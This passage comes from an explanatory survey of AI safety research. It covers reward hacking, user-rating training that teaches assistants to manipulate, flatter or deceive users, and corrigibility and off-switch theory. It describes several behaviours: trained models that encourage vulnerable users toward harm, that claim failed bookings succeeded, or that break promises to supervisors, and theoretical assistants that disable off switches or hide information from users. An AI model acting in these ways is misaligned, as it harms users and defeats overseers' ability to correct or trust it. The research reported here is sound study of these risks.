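Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses they disagree on. Suppose three models give a long answer scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, and a short answer scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The long answer has the higher average, 1.37 compared with 1.10. A cautious developer who judges each answer by its lowest score would choose the short one, because its lowest score is 1.0 and the long answer's is 0.2.

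This makes unfamiliar responses less attractive, which is what is needed in the tampering example. Such caution also has theoretical support. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the behaviour of a good policy well enough.

But models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If all three have learned that longer is better, they might give the long answer 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and even the lowest score is too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presents ensembles as a partial remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

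### Collecting fresh feedback

If the trouble comes from responses unlike the training data, a developer can collect new comparisons of the responses that the policy now produces, and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by

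β × d × log k

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, a single round ends well past the peak, with a true reward of 0.79. Four rounds, each covering a distance of 2.5, would end with 6.33. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up from round to round. Fresh feedback also does not reduce the random errors that lower α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds using small language models, with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next. The gains levelled off after about three rounds for most versions, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version. The general pattern is consistent with the prediction, since a logarithm also flattens quickly.

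Training the reward model in each round on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Wolf and colleagues also found that a policy often failed to recover if it started from one that had already over-optimised. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, although it gave up some flexibility. Restarting would be awkward for a company that continually updates a live assistant, as Cursor does, because each version builds on the previous one's behaviour.

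New comparisons also cannot correct a mistake that raters cannot see. If raters approve of a log that hides a failed installation, every round will add more examples that favour hiding the failure.

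## Do assistants trained on user approval learn to manipulate users?

An assistant can raise its ratings by helping users more or by influencing how they judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first controlled demonstration that a language model trained on users' ratings can learn to influence them. They used simulated users in four settings:

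| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip or act as if it had not tried |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
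| Politics | Asks about a divisive issue | To agree with even extreme views |

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another language model wrote 128,000 different situations to start the conversations. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The current model talks to the simulated users.
2. A language model playing each user rates the replies.
3. The best-rated conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down.
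4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The last step used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. It suits real products because a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer.

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. This also happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The model learned this behaviour from conversations of only one or two exchanges, so long conversations were not necessary. In exploratory tests with up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce much more harm.

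### Singling out 2% of users

Not everyone in therapy would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded good advice. A short description of each user's background contained hints about which group they belonged to.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one example, the trained model received two openings that differed only in the user's character traits, and it behaved harmfully only towards the user who seemed easy to influence. The same result occurred when the descriptions distinguished vulnerable users by something other than gullibility.

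Good ratings from the majority don't protect the minority, because a model scores highest by treating the two groups differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a reply scores 1 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that tells the groups apart and gives each the reply it likes averages 1. Reducing the vulnerable share to 0.1% shrinks the advantage of targeting from 0.02 to 0.001 but does not remove it. Limited data or a penalty for moving away from the original model could still stop training from finding such a small gain.

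The researchers also let a trained therapy model reason in private before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This reasoning is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, because language models can produce explanations that do not match how they reached their answers.

### Why safety training and filtering fell short

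Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since models trained on the ratings often scored no worse than the original model, and the therapy model that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original.

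They then used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

Using a judge to filter the training conversations failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the best-rated conversations that remained were borderline cases, and a model trained on those still learned to produce clearly harmful replies. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the problem. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether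 they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect, since a good assistant might ask the same question.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

The researchers decided how the vulnerable users would give ratings, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist and the model can recognise them. It cannot show how many real people rate assistants this way, or whether real conversations contain clear enough signs of who is vulnerable. Williams and colleagues accept that the advice setting is unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

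The booking result relies less on unusual users because it depends on the kind of hidden failure Lang and colleagues analysed. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing harmful models would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions.

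### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please or agree with users too much is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

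OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

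OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the problem. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at pleasing people. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when such trials look good.

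OpenAI's update is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to harmful behaviour in a widely used assistant, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the simulated experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings. OpenAI also described a general change in the model's manner, with no sign that the model singled out vulnerable people.

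### How flattery affects trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

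The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those with the endorsing chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

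People nevertheless preferred the flattering responses, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher across the experiments. Where the researchers measured trust in an AI, participants' trust was 6% to 8% higher in the flattering AI's competence and 6% to 9% higher in its integrity. They were also 13% more willing to return to it. Neither the tone of the responses (warm or neutral) nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a difference to how much the responses changed their view of the conflict.

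The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, so part of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval.

These experiments randomly assigned people to chatbots, so they show that flattery causes higher ratings. A developer who trains on such ratings would therefore reward flattery. But the survey of 11 models only measured how they behaved and did not test what caused that behavior.

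### Did training on approval cause it?

Two studies of openly published models traced sycophancy through the stages of training. A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally, in preference training, to produce answers that people or other models prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three measures of sycophancy. After the imitation stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

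User feedback should not be blamed for all the flattery that Cheng and colleagues observed, but the study by Yang and colleagues does not rule it out as a cause. Much of the imitation data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the flattery could have come from there. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Preference training on a published dataset is also a much weaker test than repeatedly optimising for the ratings of a model's own users, as Williams and colleagues did.

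*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found two behaviours with different origins. All the models tested gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, even those trained only to predict text. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason was largely absent from those models but appeared in every version with further training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models trained only to predict text often gave in to objections. Their test differed in that the objections became increasingly forceful, some included justifications and citations, and the replies judged were free-form. Neither study isolates the effect of ratings from real users.

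### Learning the intent or learning the score

A model that earns high ratings may have learned what users want or what the rating process rewards. If the ratings are accurate, both produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to tell them apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on what it believes its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4.

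Their method changes a model's beliefs and measures how its behaviour responds. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, describing a grader that favours one coding style and users who favour another. A second copy learned the reverse. Neither set of documents showed how an AI behaves. For a style f, the measure is

gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader likes f and users dislike it) − (how often it uses f when users like f and the grader dislikes it)

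A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers needed the grader and users to disagree because a model told only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 coding tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents instead described conflicts between users and the leadership.

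*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, also covers a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
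|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had learned from documents in which the grader rewards honesty, its 9% would look like a large improvement in character. The 87% shows that this honesty depended heavily on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar result.

For an assistant trained on approval, the grader is the user's rating or a model that predicts it. Wherever the rating and θ agree, an assistant that has learned to pursue the rating will look like one that has learned θ, and more training on such cases cannot distinguish the two. The rating and θ disagree when a booking fails without the user noticing, or when a user rates bad advice highly. Penalising a particular lie may teach the assistant only that its grader checks for that lie.

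The grader in the o3 experiment's documents was an automatic one for code, so the experiment does not show models manipulating users. It covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was clear on some tests but mixed on others. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the change. They also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. For a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

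### Judging help after its consequences

One way to make ratings harder to exploit is to collect them later. A user who rates shopping advice at the end of a conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared two quantities:

immediate value = expected benefit according to what the user believes after the conversation

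hindsight value = expected benefit according to a separate prediction of what will happen

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) therefore uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback. The simulation may be wrong, but if it does not depend on what the assistant told the user, the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by making false promises.

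They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a user might need an 8K television and have to ask the assistant which of three models is 8K. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable television is worth −1. Buying a suitable one is worth the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable model costs $400 is worth 0.8.

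When a small Llama model was trained on immediate ratings from simulated users, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of the advice fell below zero. The model had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When the simulated users rated with hindsight instead, satisfaction and true value rose together. The comparison was controlled, so the difference comes from when the users gave feedback.

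They then tested the two kinds of model with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
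|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told the harmful assistant from the useful one.

The outcome was easy to judge here because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. People who didn't buy anything got no new information, so their second rating could not show that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

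### When the later judgement is influenced too

The theory behind RLHS treats the user's preferences as fixed. If the assistant can change them, it can also change the later rating. Carroll and colleagues found this weakness in letting the user's final self judge. In the advice setting of the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, users who took up the harmful habit enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so collecting the rating after the action gave the assistant a stronger incentive to encourage the habit.

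A similar problem could arise with the people in the study by Cheng and colleagues. If an assistant convinces someone that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, that person may see the end of the friendship as proof that the advice was right. The outcome is real, but the assistant has influenced how the user interprets it.

Data from a deployed assistant suggest that later ratings reveal some harms but not others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that risked distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than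 average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. Some regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me." But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. These figures cover only people who chose to give a rating, and cannot show what caused the difference. They fit the objection, though, because users can report a message they regret but have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold.

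An outside evaluator could spot the false belief, and would be harder to target because the assistant knows nothing about them. Williams and colleagues consider this one advantage of paid raters over users. But an outsider knows less about θ, and would have to guess whether a message that sounds wrong for most people was what this user meant to send.

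## Does uncertainty about the reward keep an assistant open to correction?

An assistant that has learned the wrong reward does less harm if the user can stop it. But an assistant that treats its learned reward as final has a reason to avoid being stopped. If a coding assistant is certain that a folder should be deleted, asking for permission can only delay or block the deletion, so it scores better by not asking. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. One proposal for making assistants corrigible is to leave them unsure of what the user wants, so that they learn something useful from a correction.

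### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this proposal with a one-round assistance game. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the user, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It has three options:

- Act at once, for a reward of U. This includes disabling the off switch.
- Switch itself off, for a reward of 0.
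- Wait. The user then either allows the action, for U, or switches the assistant off, for 0.

Suppose restructuring a file is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. A user who judges perfectly will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the user's decision is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse with such a user, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

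This works only because the user's decision depends on U. If a power cut stopped the assistant 40% of the time whatever it was doing, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and acting at once would be better.

Real users also make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, then

value of waiting = 0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is above 0.4 as long as e is below about 0.45, so even a careless user is worth consulting. But the limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

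| Belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the user's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | Never better |

Once the assistant is certain that the action is worth 4, waiting is worth 4(1 − e), so any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting. This can be the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

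They also derived a formula for an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how sharply the user's approval rises with U, and c is the probability that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. Waiting is therefore most attractive when the assistant is very unsure and the user's decisions closely follow what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error and found that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

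Too much uncertainty about the reward can make an assistant less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less able to pick an action worth proposing, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Why the incentive fades

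Every approval or refusal is evidence about θ, so an assistant that learns well moves down the table. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who gives a robot a long series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then decides whether to obey. The robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Milli and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

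A confident assistant may stop deferring to a human even if the human rarely makes mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

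This seems to conflict with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because an assistant that defers has to do what Alice says. If her error rate is 2% and the assistant can decide for itself after hearing her answer, listening does no harm, but the assistant will book the hotel whatever she says.

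An assistant might also avoid correction long before it is confident. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that it could prevent shutdown, learn what people want in some other way, and then act. Suppose the user in the file example errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 2.4 − 0.44 = 1.96. If the assistant could disable its switch and study the user's past work, it might cut the error rate to 2%, though doing so would lower the plan's value by 0.1. The plan is then worth 2.4 − 0.088 − 0.1 = 2.21, so the assistant should disable the switch even though it is still very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game has this limitation because the user's decision is the only source of information in it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational user, and what other information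 is available.

Disobedience would not hurt the user on average if the assistant's prior and human model were right, because the assistant would disobey only when it expected the user to benefit. Arbital accepts that a developer who had a prior sure to lead to the right values could let the assistant act on them. The disagreement is about what happens when the developer has no such prior. Permanent uncertainty does not by itself keep the assistant open to correction. If no observation, including a correction from the user, could show which of two rewards is correct, the assistant would maximise their average as if that were a known reward.

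### A mistake the assistant cannot doubt

An assistant can be uncertain about some parts of the reward and still be certain about a part it has wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips.

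Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example. An assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead. An assistant with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the user says.

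The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the user loses on average even if everything else goes perfectly. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because the faulty assistant still rates continuing more highly. More evidence about θ does not help either, because the error is in the formula, not in the assistant's belief about θ.

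The user does better if programmers hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown command. The user can recommend the safe action and shut down any assistant that ignores the recommendation, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will. Carey considered two ways to fix this by changing the reward:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty assistant stop, but it also makes a correctly programmed one stop, so neither does anything useful.
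- Paying the assistant what it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button has a small cost. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example because the assistant can use the button's hardware for something else.

Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it should work even if the prior or reward function is wrong. The paper recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify, and an assistant with no incentive to remove it, but does not show how to build such a system.

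### Wider priors and separate deference

One reply to Carey is to let the assistant consider more possibilities. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose reward model lacked some features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but eventually learned to do as well as possible. This suggests that developers should include too many features rather than too few.

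Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether they fit the model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey objects that the test would miss some faults. A robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action would predict every order correctly, and could then carry out the bad one every time.

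A developer could instead limit the assistant's confidence, so that it never treats the reward as fully learned, but this may achieve little. In the table above, an assistant capped at 99% confidence would still wait only for users who make mistakes less than 1.2% of the time. In Carey's game, a cap would achieve nothing, because the faulty assistant prefers the risky action for every value of θ.

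A more direct reply is to make deference a goal of its own. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the assistant five separate rewards, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. They are weighted so that the task can never outweigh deference. Suppose waiting for permission earns 20 and acting without it loses 20. The file is worth between −5 and 4, so the assistant will wait even if it is certain its edit is good and knows the user often makes mistakes.

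Nayebi proved that this works in a one-round game, and that small errors in the learned rewards cause only a small risk of failure. A reversed sign in the reward for deference would still be disastrous, but that reward is much easier to check than a model of everything a user might want. The main disadvantage is that the assistant waits whenever it can, so it loses the benefit Milli and colleagues found in disobeying mistaken orders. Nayebi also proved that deference alone does not guarantee good results. A guaranteed benefit requires, among other things, that the user stops the assistant whenever the action looks worse than stopping, which a user who approves every request without reading it does not do.

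Other researchers have also stopped relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert an existing goal into one that accepts updates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the interaction between a person and an AI as a game, but doesn't require the AI to be unsure of the person's preferences or to learn them.

### When the assistant knows something the user does not

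The original game assumes that the user knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

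| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version should refuse, because the average for that version is −1, and a user with the new version should agree, because the average is 2. The overall average is then 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant with exactly the right goal and a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without permission.

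If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it has, the user could make the right decision in all four cases. The average would then rise to 2, and the assistant could always defer. But in other examples, Garber and colleagues found that limited communication or a better-informed user made the assistant defer less.

### Would an assistant that shares the user's goal hide things?

Lang and colleagues showed that an assistant trained on ratings can gain by hiding a failed installation. In an assistance game, the assistant tries to help the user rather than earn a rating. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an assistant could still have a reason to hide information. In the paper, an assistant interferes with the user's observations if it chooses an action that gives the user less information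 than another action with otherwise the same effects.

In their first, encouraging result, Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. Suppose an installation of CUDA succeeds half the time and error messages are off by default. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without messages, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. With messages, the user runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns the messages on.

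They also found three situations in which an assistant with the right goal would withhold or distort information. In the first, the assistant knows something useful but has no other way to communicate it. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the user's other software. If it cannot send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. It no longer has this reason to hide them if it can explain the problem without penalty and the user understands.

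In the second case, the assistant needs to find out what the user prefers. A user is choosing between two computers for a job, both designed for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one designed for graphics processing. It can make one of the user's two options look like a graphics machine and see which the user picks. If the user can state the preference directly, the assistant no longer has this reason to mislead them.

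The third reason is that more information may lead the user to make more mistakes. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary says which is better, and the full manual also gives the values. A Boltzmann-rational user who reads the summary compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly with probability σ(4) = 0.982, for an average value of 3.93. A user who reads the manual compares either 1 or 7 with 0 and chooses correctly with probability σ(1) = 0.731 or σ(7) = 0.999, for an average value of (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) / 2 = 3.86. The assistant should therefore show only the summary. This reason remains even with better communication, but it depends on people making mistakes in the way the Boltzmann formula describes.

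Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. A user who knows why the list is short learns more from it than from the full list. But real users rarely know an assistant's policy, so they may believe the false description of a computer.

In a simulation with five products, the user and the assistant knew different facts about the products, and the assistant could hide some products from the user. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only reduced the reward, but it became more useful as the assistant gained private information. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which left the user no real choice. An assistant that underestimates its user's judgement could therefore take decisions away from someone able to make them.

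### Corrigible assistance in one round

The July 2026 method by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac makes a robot easier to redirect by changing how it interprets people's actions. Their game has no off switch, and they call a robot corrigible if the person can always steer it to the right goal, whatever it believed at first.

In the block-building example described earlier, a literal robot fails this test. If it starts with a belief below 1/3 in the shape the person wants, it will build the other shape whether the person adds a block at the side or on top. The new method avoids this by working through four models in turn:

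1. A person who works alone and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot, which assumes it is watching that person and sometimes makes mistakes.
3. A person who chooses each action by predicting how the literal robot will respond.
4. A pragmatic robot, which assumes it is watching the third model's person. This is the robot that actually acts.

The third model explains why a block at the side becomes a sign of the first shape. After a block on top, the literal robot's best response is a block at the side whichever shape it assumes is wanted, so the robot is less likely to make a mistake. Someone who wants the second shape therefore prefers to put a block on top.

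Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that the resulting pair of policies is optimal if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The calculation is fast because the time it takes grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions open to each player. In experiments, they calculated the robot's belief in the block example for different starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. The literal robot's belief stayed below its ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty as the person became more rational.

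The method gains this speed by covering only a narrow class of problems. Every goal needs a different signal, so there cannot be more goals than actions the person can take, which rules out problems like the Minecraft task. If two goals share a best action, the algorithm reports that it cannot solve the game. The method also depends on people signalling as the model predicts. In Milli and Dragan's experiment with human demonstrations, a pragmatic robot was no more accurate than a literal one, even when people were trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot still responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

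Responding strongly to one action is risky when people make mistakes. Suppose only 1% of people want the first shape, and everyone places the signalling block correctly 90% of the time. Then 0.9% of all people place the block at the side because they want the first shape, and 9.9% place it there by mistake when they want the second. Only about one in twelve blocks at the side comes from someone who wants the first shape, but the method's final policy treats every one as certain. The off-switch game implies that a robot that is certain after one block has no reason to defer when the person tries to correct the mistake.
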